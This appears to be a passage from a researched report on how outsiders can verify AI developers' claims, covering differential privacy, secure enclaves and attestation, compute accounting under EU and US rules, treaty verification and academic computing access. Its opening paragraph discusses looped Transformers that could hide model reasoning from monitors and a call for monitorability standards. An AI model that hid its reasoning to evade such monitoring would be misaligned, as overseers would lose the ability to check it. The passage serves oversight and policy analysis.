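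Future models may give auditors less to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same internal layers several times before writing anything. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could not read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. If developers measured monitorability the same way and published the result for every new model, outsiders could at least tell whether it was getting worse.

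## Can a developer prove that data and models are kept private and secure?

The records an auditor wants to see often contain other people's documents. A developer therefore needs ways to use this data, and to let others check how it is used, without exposing it. Brundage and colleagues described three software techniques for this in 2020: federated learning, differential privacy and encrypted computation. They also wanted better security features in the chips that run AI.

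By late 2026, an iPhone could check which software would handle an AI request before sending it to a server. Google had trained a language model with a mathematical limit on what it could reveal about its training data, but the model performed much worse than its ordinary counterpart.

### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Suppose the translation company wants to learn from corrections that users make on their phones. It sends the current model to each phone, which trains its copy on the corrections stored there and returns only the changes to the model. The company averages the changes from many phones, uses the average to update the shared model, and repeats the process.

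Because the corrections stay on the phones, neither a dishonest employee nor a thief who breaks into the company's servers can read them there. But the model may still memorise a phrase from one user's document and repeat it to another user. The model is also easier to steal because every phone receives a copy. The phones also have to send back a lot of data. If a model has one billion parameters and each takes up two bytes, every phone would send two gigabytes per round unless the company compressed the changes.

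### Differential privacy

Differential privacy reduces the risk of memorisation by limiting how much any one record can affect a result. Brundage and colleagues illustrated this with a survey. Suppose the question is whether someone has ever cheated in an exam. Each respondent tosses a coin in private and answers honestly if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

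A person who has cheated says "yes" with probability 3/4, with 1/2 from the honest answer and 1/4 from the second toss. A person who has not cheated says "yes" with probability 1/4, so anyone who says "yes" can attribute the answer to the coin.

The researchers can still estimate how common cheating is. If the true share of cheats is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 3p/4 + (1 − p)/4, which equals 1/4 + p/2. If 40% of respondents say "yes", the estimate for p is 30%.

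The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. In the survey, changing one person's true answer changes the probability of either reply by at most a factor of three. So e^ε is 3, and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

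The coin tosses limit what an observer can learn from an answer, but it still reveals something. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that a respondent had cheated should raise that to about 56% after hearing "yes". The tosses also make the survey less precise. With 1,000 respondents, they roughly double the margin of error, from about 3 percentage points to 6.

Differential privacy protects against different people depending on who adds the noise. In the survey, respondents add it themselves, so even the researchers never learn anyone's true answer. If a developer adds noise while training a model, the noise protects people's data from the model's users, but the developer still sees the original data. Developers can combine differential privacy with federated learning to deal with both risks.

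### Encrypted computation

Encrypted computation lets a company process data that it cannot read. One method, secure multi-party computation, splits each number into parts and sends them to servers run by different organisations. To hide the number 7, a user might send 52 to one server and −45 to another. A second user might hide 5 as −20 and 25. Each server adds the parts it received, giving 32 and −20, and the two totals add up to 12. If the users choose their parts randomly, neither organisation can work out the original numbers unless the two share what they hold.

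Multiplication is harder because the servers have to exchange extra messages. A language model with one billion parameters may need about a billion multiplications for each word it writes, so the extra communication adds up quickly. Homomorphic encryption, another method, performs arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers, but this takes much more computation than ordinary arithmetic.

In return, the translation company could process a document without seeing it, and the customer could use the model without being able to copy it. Brundage and colleagues thought this might also help developers share sensitive models with auditors.

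### Google's private language model

Google used differential privacy throughout the training of VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters. According to *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the model was the largest open one trained this way from the start.

At each training step, the program calculated how each passage of text would change the model. It limited the size of each change, added the changes together and then added random noise. Google used an average of about 518,000 passages per step so that the noise would be small compared with the combined change, and so do less damage.

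VaultGemma's ε is at most 2, so adding or removing one passage of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 7.4, plus an allowance of about one in nine billion.

The guarantee is weaker for someone whose secret appears in many passages. Google's method could select the same document up to seven times. For seven identical passages, the usual bound rises to an ε of 14, or a factor of more than a million. The actual leakage might be far smaller, but the guarantee itself would offer little protection.

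Google also tested for memorisation. It gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared the model's continuations with the original text. It found no exact or approximate copies, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some text.

The loss of quality was large on most of these tests:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2, from 2019 |
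|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not given |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Differential privacy may not be the only reason for the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2.

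Training a model with differential privacy may also make it produce more false claims. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues trained an older model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles about AI that were not in its earlier training data, then had it write articles on the same topics. An automated checker judged 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training with an ε of 16, and 31.6% with an ε of 8, the strictest setting. The model had scored 32.9% before this training, so with an ε of 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics.

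These differences are small, and the one for an ε of 16 was not statistically significant when the researchers compared averages for each topic. But human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles, and VaultGemma was less accurate than the ordinary Gemma models. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A hospital that used differential privacy to protect patient records might therefore get a model that makes up more medical facts.

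Google released VaultGemma's weights, so anyone can test how the model behaves, but the weights do not show whether Google added the right amount of noise. To confirm the value of ε, an auditor would need the training code and trustworthy records of the run.

### The tools other developers can use

In 2020, the main users of these techniques were large technology companies, because they employed experts in both machine learning and cryptography. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to support open-source projects, such as OpenMined and Microsoft SEAL, that would make the techniques easier to use.

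Avin and colleagues reported in 2021 that two free libraries for differential privacy, Opacus and TensorFlow Privacy, had grown particularly quickly, but that standard software was still lacking and many developers did not know about the techniques. Google later built VaultGemma with JAX Privacy, one of its own open libraries. This was a serious use of shared tools, although a company like Google could have managed without them.

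The recommendation also called for common measures of performance, but ε alone is not one, because developers may calculate it per passage, per document or per person. If each person's data filled many passages, a model with an ε of 2 per passage could protect people less well than one with an ε of 4 per person.

### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

In a secure enclave, the processor hides data from the machine's operator by encrypting the enclave's memory with keys the operator does not have. Inside the enclave, the program works on unencrypted data, so it runs much faster than it would on encrypted data.

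The user still needs to know that the enclave exists and what is running in it. Remote attestation provides this evidence. If the translation company used it, the process might go like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and a certificate that lets others recognise its signatures.
2. When the translation program starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the code.
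3. The user's phone asks for proof and sends a new random number, so that the company cannot reuse an old reply.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint, the random number and a public encryption key. Only the enclave holds the matching key for decryption.
5. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If everything matches, it encrypts the document with the public key and sends it.

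Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless. If the approved program copied every document to an advertiser, all five steps would still succeed. Someone the user trusts must therefore inspect the code and confirm that its fingerprint matches the one on the list.

### The cost of confidential computing

In 2020, enclaves were available on general-purpose processors but not on specialised AI chips such as Google's TPUs. Brundage and colleagues cited Myelin, a system that trained a small image classifier inside an enclave. Each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes, up from 12.3 without privacy protection, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%.

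Both figures, including the small delay of about 5%, come from a CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. Developers normally train large models on graphics processors (GPUs), which are much faster for this work. Researchers had demonstrated enclaves on GPUs by then, but Brundage and colleagues thought these enclaves needed to become more practical.

Nvidia now builds this protection, which it calls confidential computing, into its main AI processors. It works with a protected area on the CPU and encrypts data travelling between the chips. Two studies from 2026 measured how much the protection slows the processors.

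| Nvidia processor | Task | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Running Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| H100 | Running Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| B200 | Running models with well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| B200 | Running models with standard software | 30–40% |
| B200 | Training a model on eight processors | 10–13% |

The H100 figures are calculated from measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The paper reports the losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower output in confidential mode instead of the normal output. The first word of an answer also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive in confidential mode.

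The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They found that encryption hardly slowed the GPU's arithmetic but added about 12 microseconds each time the CPU gave the GPU an instruction. In an artificial test with about 181 instructions per step, confidential mode took 2.41 times as long as normal mode. When they bundled the instructions, it took 1.04 times as long.

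Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, has an interest in showing that the overhead is low. Still, their explanation is specific enough for others to test. Neither study examined whether the protection would withstand an attack. Wang and colleagues had also switched off Secure Boot, which checks software as a machine starts.

These processors largely meet the 2020 recommendation for GPUs. A company that configures the software well can now process private documents on them without a severe loss of speed.

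### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promised to use people's data only to answer their requests, to keep none of it afterwards and to prevent even its own staff from reading it. The translation company in the earlier example would need to support much the same claims.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how outsiders can check some of this. The company records a fingerprint of all the software its servers run in a public log, and cannot remove an entry without people noticing. It also promises to publish the software within 90 days. Researchers can run a nearly identical version on their own Macs. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company has also released source code for some of the most sensitive parts, including the attestation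 system.

The user's device sends a request only after confirming that the server has a valid certificate and that its software matches an entry in the log. The device encrypts each request so that only a small group of servers can read it, and a relay run by an outside company hides the user's internet address. This makes it hard for an attacker who has taken over one server to direct a particular person's requests to that server.

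Outsiders have found at least one serious flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, founder of a company called Sentry, $150,000 for reporting a weakness that could have let an attacker alter protected files and redirect data about the system's operation, according to Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*. A system open to inspection can still have serious flaws, but inspection gave Apple a chance to fix this one.

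Users must still trust Apple in several ways. The security company Trail of Bits warned in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple also designed the chips in the original servers and writes the software that iPhones use to check the servers. It could in principle deceive its customers by certifying a server that reported a false fingerprint. New software may also run for up to 90 days before anyone outside Apple can study it, although the log prevents Apple from quietly substituting a different version later.

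Apple relies partly on third parties to fill these gaps. An outside observer monitors its checks on new servers, and Apple has commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that prepares servers for use.

In June 2026, Apple began extending the service to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that Apple keeps a verifiable record of the hardware and that its devices accept only software Apple has approved. Users now depend on more companies, but Apple no longer makes all the chips that attest to its claims. The full protections were not yet in place that June, and Apple planned to add them during testing.

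### When the machine's owner is the attacker

Enclaves are less reliable against someone with physical access to the machine. Researchers have sometimes defeated enclave protections, though Brundage and colleagues thought an attacker would usually need fairly extreme measures. Apple's design assumes that a sophisticated attacker with physical access might extract data while a server is processing it. To make this harder, Apple takes detailed images of each server's components and installs a switch that detects tampering.

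These precautions protect customers from thieves because Apple wants them to work. But a dishonest owner could disable a tamper switch, take chips apart in private and practise on spare machines. An owner who extracted a chip's signing key might be able to forge attestations for software that was not running in an enclave.

Attestation is therefore better evidence that a hacker or curious employee cannot read a document than that the company itself never could. This difference matters more to governments that might want to use chips to verify a treaty than to someone translating a contract. To verify that data is secure even against a determined owner of the hardware, outsiders would also need to inspect the hardware.

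### What frontier developers use it for

Google, a frontier developer, uses this approach to support its privacy claims to users. Its Private AI Compute runs Gemini models in enclaves. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google has published a tamper-proof record of the server software and the results of an independent audit, and that devices will be able to check the software before sending personal data.

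The design resembles Google's Project Oak, which Brundage and colleagues described in 2020. Oak's developers wanted to attach rules to data and let it move only between enclaves that could show they would follow those rules.

Google plans to let Private AI Compute keep information between sessions. Until now, the system has erased everything when a task ended. Google would store the information in encrypted form, and only users' devices would hold the keys. Keeping this information could make an assistant more useful, but a flaw might expose months of someone's conversations instead of a single request.

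Enclaves can also protect the developer's model. Nvidia's system encrypts model weights while they are in use, which helps prevent a cloud company from copying them. Brundage and colleagues hoped for a stronger guarantee, that a model would never leave a particular chip. Encryption alone does not provide this, because a developer could still approve software that exports the weights.

Auditors could use attestation to check which model a company is running. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues suggested that hardware might show whether a cloud service had substituted a weaker model for the one it advertised. A signed fingerprint of the weights could also show that customers are using the model an evaluator tested, without revealing the weights to the customers or the evaluator. The evidence that Apple and Google publish mainly concerns how their servers handle users' data. An auditor could not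 use it to determine whether the model is safe, or whether the developer had permission to use the training data.

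## Can outsiders verify how much computing power a project used?

An auditor who has confirmed which model a company is running may still not know whether it has trained other models. Training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks, so Brundage and colleagues suggested that the auditor could look for a gap between the computing power the company has and the amount it reported using. They also thought employees could hold their company to account more easily if they knew how it divided its computing power between projects.

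Suppose a developer owns 20,000 H100 processors, which provide about 175 million processor-hours a year. It reports using 31 million hours to train its main model, 90 million to serve customers and 40 million for experiments. That leaves 14 million hours unexplained, enough at typical speeds for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which is comparable to estimates for GPT-4. But the chips might have been idle or broken during those hours, which are only 8% of the total. To find out, an auditor would need reliable figures for everything the chips did, and a developer that publishes anything usually gives only the training compute of a finished model.

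### Why the figures were hard to compare

In 2020, AI researchers often reported the compute behind a result, but they had no standard way to count it. Brundage and colleagues wrote that numerical precision, mixed hardware and pretrained models complicated the count.

Chips process numbers faster when the numbers are stored with fewer binary digits. According to Nvidia, an H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one. Two projects with the same operation count may therefore need different amounts of chip time. A project that uses several types of chip has to combine figures for all of them. A team that starts from someone else's model could report only the computing it did itself, or add the much larger amount used to build the original.

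If a company's first two training runs fail and it releases the model from the third, it could likewise report the computing power used in the third run alone or in all three.

The popular mixture-of-experts design has since added another source of confusion, because these models use only some of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only the active parameters when it estimates compute. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, counting the full trillion would overstate the compute twentyfold.

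### One model, two answers

Meta published enough about its largest Llama 3.1 model for outsiders to estimate the training compute in two ways.

The first starts from the model's design. For each token of training text, each parameter takes part in about six operations: two when the model makes its prediction, and four when the training program works out how to improve it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the model's size as 405 billion parameters and its training text as 15.6 trillion tokens:

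6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25.

The second method starts from the chips. It multiplies the time they ran by their peak speed and by their utilisation, the share of that peak they achieved. A copy of Meta's model card in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* gives 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta trained mainly in a 16-bit format, so the peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second. It reported utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on how it had arranged the chips, and 41% for one of its main configurations:

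30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.41 ≈ 4.50 × 10^25 FLOP

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Method | Assumption | Result (FLOP) | Compared with the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Six operations per parameter per token | 3.79 × 10^25 | – |
| Design | Nvidia's fuller count for this model | 4.13 × 10^25 | 9% higher |
| Chips | 38% utilisation | 4.17 × 10^25 | 10% higher |
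| Chips | 41% utilisation | 4.50 × 10^25 | 19% higher |
| Chips | 43% utilisation | 4.72 × 10^25 | 25% higher |
| Chips | 50% utilisation | 5.49 × 10^25 | 45% higher |

Utilisation causes most of the disagreement. The chip-based estimate would match the simple formula if utilisation had averaged 34.5% over all the hours Meta reported. That is plausible, because Meta measured utilisation of 38% to 43% while training was running, and training often stopped. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period, many caused by faulty processors, though it said more than 90% of the time was still productive. If exactly 90% of the hours were productive, the estimate at 41% utilisation falls to 4.05 × 10^25.

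The simple formula also gives a slightly low result, because it leaves out some of the work of relating each token to the others in a passage. Nvidia's count includes this work, assuming passages of 8,192 tokens. With both corrections, the two methods differ by about 2%. This agreement is partly luck, since the model card does not include how much of the time went on interruptions or later stages of training. Still, it suggests that outsiders can check a compute claim fairly well if the developer publishes the model's size, the amount of training text, the processor-hours and the utilisation.

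Even researchers working from the same public facts can disagree about how much computing power a project used. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, *UberWeb* gives a training compute of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives 9.46 × 10^23, or 31% more.

### The most detailed accounts

The 2020 report called for a full account of the computing power used in one project, but Meta's figures mostly cover final models. Meta also trained many small models to decide how large the main one should be, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP for each. Omitting these probably makes little difference, because even a hundred of the largest would add less than 3% to the total. But Meta did not publish how much computing power its other experiments used in total.

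*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2022) came closer. BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion parameters, built by BigScience, a research collaboration coordinated by Hugging Face. The paper reported that the final training run took about 1.08 million processor-hours. That run accounted for only about 37% of the electricity the project's computing used. The rest went to smaller models, tests and other experiments, so a report on the final run alone would have left out most of that electricity use.

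The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, later did something similar for a series of its models. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), Morrison and colleagues estimated that development had about half the environmental impact of the final training runs.

These studies largely meet the recommendation, although they were designed to measure environmental harm and focused on energy and carbon instead of FLOP. They also show why an auditor should be careful with a single training figure. Development used more electricity than final training in one project and about half as much as final training in the other, so an auditor could not simply add a standard allowance for experiments to the training figure.

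### Estimates for closed models

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has estimated the training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It worked from unofficial reports that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100 processors for 90 to 100 days, at roughly a third of their peak speed. This is the same chip-based method as in the Llama example, but OpenAI has not confirmed any of the inputs.

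Epoch AI expects its most confident estimates to be within a factor of three of the truth, the next group within a factor of ten, and the most speculative within a factor of about 30. Even with a margin of error of a factor of three, the true figure for GPT-4 could be anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25, so outsiders could not have refuted OpenAI if it had claimed to have used less than 10^25.

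Newer training methods make such estimates harder. In reinforcement learning, a model may make many long attempts at each task, and the compute used depends on their number and length. An outsider who knows only the model's size and the amount of text in its initial training could miss a large part of the total compute.

### What the law tells developers to count

Compute measurement was one of the mechanisms that Avin and colleagues dropped in 2021. Within three years, the United States and the European Union had both set legal thresholds for training compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and its developer must notify the European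 Commission within two weeks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26. The largest Llama 3.1 model is above the European threshold but below the American ones.

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count, as a general rule, all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. It gives these examples:

| Work | Does it count towards the 10^25 threshold? |
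|---|---|
| Training that changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red teaming | No |
| Exploratory research that only teaches the staff something | No |
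| Training a larger "parent" model from which this one learns | No |
| Training separate models that score its answers | No |

These rules settle several of the questions from 2020. Developers count every operation equally, whatever its precision, and may use either of the two methods. They must document their assumptions and give an estimate that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. For Llama 3.1, every estimate in the earlier table is within 30% of 3.8 × 10^25 except the one that assumes 50% utilisation.

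A margin of 30% matters more near the threshold, where a developer could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 when the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25.

The exclusion of parent models could matter even more. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP training a trillion-parameter model for internal use, then uses it to generate two trillion tokens of text to train a smaller model with 100 billion parameters. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training the smaller model takes 1.2 × 10^24, so the company would count 5.2 × 10^24, about half the threshold. The smaller model might have learned much of what the larger one could do. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it would first need a reason to examine the model.

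One of the Commission's examples shows how much a compute estimate can depend on the method. The example is an unnamed language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 H100 hours, which matches what Meta reported for Llama 3.2 1B. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. *UberWeb* applies the design formula to Llama 3.2 1B and gets 5.4 × 10^22, a twelfth as much. One reason may be that Meta ran larger Llama models to guide the training of the small one, and the formula doesn't count that processor time. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses as a rough guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose.

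Companies that modify someone else's model may also need the developer's compute figure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that such a company can take on a developer's legal duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1's largest model, the limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a model that poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that modifies a secretive developer's model may therefore reach the limit much sooner.

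California's law requires developers to count both integer and floating-point operations, from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. But it does not prescribe a method or a margin of error, so two developers could count the same work differently.

### Who can check the count

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Shortly before then, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

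LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes draft rules under which the European Commission could request access to a developer's source code, model weights and infrastructure. With access to the infrastructure, officials might be able to check the developer's reported computing use against the chips' usage logs, which no outsider can currently do for a closed model. The public would still have to rely on the officials, because the Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information.

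The 10^25 FLOP threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission had not committed to one, although LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The same plan gave energy reporting a lower priority, which is a loss for verification because outsiders could have compared electricity use with a developer's compute claim.

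### Counting chips to verify a treaty

Brundage and colleagues also considered whether countries could verify limits on military AI. No higher authority enforces arms control, so countries mostly rely on the threat that if one breaks an agreement, the others will too. A government that cannot see what its rivals are doing may assume they are cheating and build the weapon too.

According to Brundage and colleagues, arms control agreements are more likely to work when the line between permitted and prohibited weapons is clear, the weapon seems more horrible than useful, countries can check compliance, and few countries need to take part. Chips could help most with checking compliance. Brundage and colleagues called hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle", because a chip can perform only a known number of operations per second and factories have to make it from physical materials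 that inspectors can count and track. By contrast, people can copy code, data and models at almost no cost. The discussion was exploratory, and the report warned of major practical difficulties.

Inspectors could use a chip's maximum speed to set an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done, without knowing the chip's utilisation. An H100 running at full 16-bit speed would perform about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If a treaty banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a site with fewer than about 3,200 of these chips could not break the limit within a year unless it used a faster format, such as 8-bit, for which about 1,600 chips would be enough. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large sites, provided they also checked that smaller ones were not sharing a run.

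Yonadav Shavit set out how they might inspect those sites in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally saves a copy or fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to show how it produced those weights.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to match what they find to a declared run, repeating parts of the training if necessary.
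4. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can secretly collect enough for a large run.

Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a prohibited run used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 declared chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one chip used in the run. The saved weights would also have to be genuine, and a government determined to cheat would try to fake them.

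Miles Brundage returned to the subject as a co-author of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. They proposed six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and whistleblower programmes. If each layer missed half of all violations and the failures were unrelated, all six together would miss less than 2%. But a government planning to cheat would try to defeat all six at once, so the real figure could be much higher. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that some of the technology had yet to be built or stress-tested.

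Parts of such a system already exist. Some of Nvidia's AI processors can attest to the software they are running, though less reliably if the machine's owner is trying to cheat. Epoch AI uses satellite images and public permits to estimate the capacity of large data centres, but these estimates do not show what the chips are calculating. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in, though a government that wanted to hide its chips would presumably not install it.

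Tracking chips has been difficult even without a treaty. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Its middle estimate was 140,000, more than eight times the number Meta used at once to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Inspectors who sampled only declared chips would miss the smuggled ones.

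## Do academic researchers have the computing power to test industry's claims?

When a developer publishes how much compute it used for training, that figure becomes easier to check, but anyone who wants to repeat the work still needs the chips. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked governments to substantially increase funding for academic computing. Several governments have since started large programmes, but most academics still have only a few processors each, and the leading companies now keep secret much of what researchers would need to repeat their work.

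### Why academics, and for what

In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues wanted governments to fund computing power for academics so that people with no financial stake in the answer could test and dispute companies' claims. This is a narrower goal than the usual one for such funding, which is to speed up science in general. Some companies already gave academics free computing, but Brundage and colleagues warned that this help would depend on how well the companies were doing.

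The report listed four uses for the extra computing power. Applied to the invented translation company, they might look like this:

- A university trains and publishes its own translation model, so that customers have an open alternative to the company's.
- Researchers run a copy of the company's model on their own machines, where they may find problems that they would miss by sending requests to its servers.
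- An automated tester writes and scores millions of sentences to find out when the model calls a doctor "he".
- The company says its model took 10,000 chips to train, and academics try to match it with fewer.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that running a model takes less computing power than training it, so checking a model may also take far less. They still assumed that more computing power would generally help, since a tester may need to run a large model many times.

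### The size of the gap

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports how many GPUs 229 language technology researchers could use. Of about 11,200 GPUs in total, fifteen people had access to 85.6%, while 87.8% of respondents together had access to 9.7%. Researchers at large companies had the most. The exact shares mean little because one person's 3,000 GPUs make up more than a quarter of the total, but the imbalance is too large to be explained by that answer alone.

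*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) compared the hardware that research teams described in papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Teams with industry ties used hardware five times as powerful as other teams' hardware, and about 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic teams. The real gap is probably larger, since companies often publish nothing about the hardware behind their largest models.

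*$100K or 100 Days*, an April 2024 survey of academics, found that most respondents relied on machines owned by their institutions and very few rented computing from cloud companies. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), Allen and Taufer, apparently citing the same survey, report that a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and that 85% had no cloud budget.

Four GPUs are enough for some research. Nvidia's A100, one of the better GPUs in the survey, cost $19,000 and could perform 310 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, four A100s could train a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens in about three days, but they would take about 2,400 years to repeat the training of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

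Researchers with four A100 GPUs could not even run the 405-billion-parameter model in its usual form. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, and the four GPUs have 320 gigabytes of memory in total. Researchers can compress the model to about 200 gigabytes by storing each parameter in half a byte, but the compressed copy may behave differently, so testing it may not show whether a claim about the original is true.

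Russell Wald, executive director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told Marketplace that even the best-resourced universities typically have a few hundred advanced GPUs (*California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure*, 2025). The AI company xAI had about 200,000 at its first Colossus data centre in Memphis by 2025.

The computing power universities need to keep up is also growing. Allen and Taufer report that the training compute of notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months. If that continued for five years, training compute would grow about 4,000-fold, and a cluster that a university bought at the start would be tiny by comparison.

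### What governments have paid for

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers access to computing, data and models from federal agencies and from companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Government Executive (2026), the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming a permanent part of the National Science Foundation's research infrastructure.

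The table compares it with other public programmes. Several of the figures come from California Compute, a coalition campaigning for public computing, which has an interest in presenting other governments as generous.

| Programme | Size or budget | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | Pilot capacity equal to about 5,000 H100s | Moving from pilot to permanent programme |
| AI Research Resource, United Kingdom | £300 million; the largest machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips | Isambard-AI opened in July 2025 |
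| AI Factories, European Union | Part of a €7 billion supercomputing budget for 2021–2027 | 15 planned by 2026, with free access for researchers |
| Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, Canada | Up to C$2 billion, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers | Announced in 2024 |
| Empire AI, New York State | $400 million | A consortium of universities |
| Redtail, University of Utah | $50 million, including $15 million from the state legislature | Online since July 2026 |
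| CalCompute, California | No dedicated state money by May 2026 | Planned in law |

NAIRR has grown quickly. It had supported more than 400 research teams by September 2025, when the government invited bids to run a permanent version, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. A year later, it had supported about 900 teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, written for the San Diego Supercomputer Center (Bruch, 2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF) counted more than 800 research projects.

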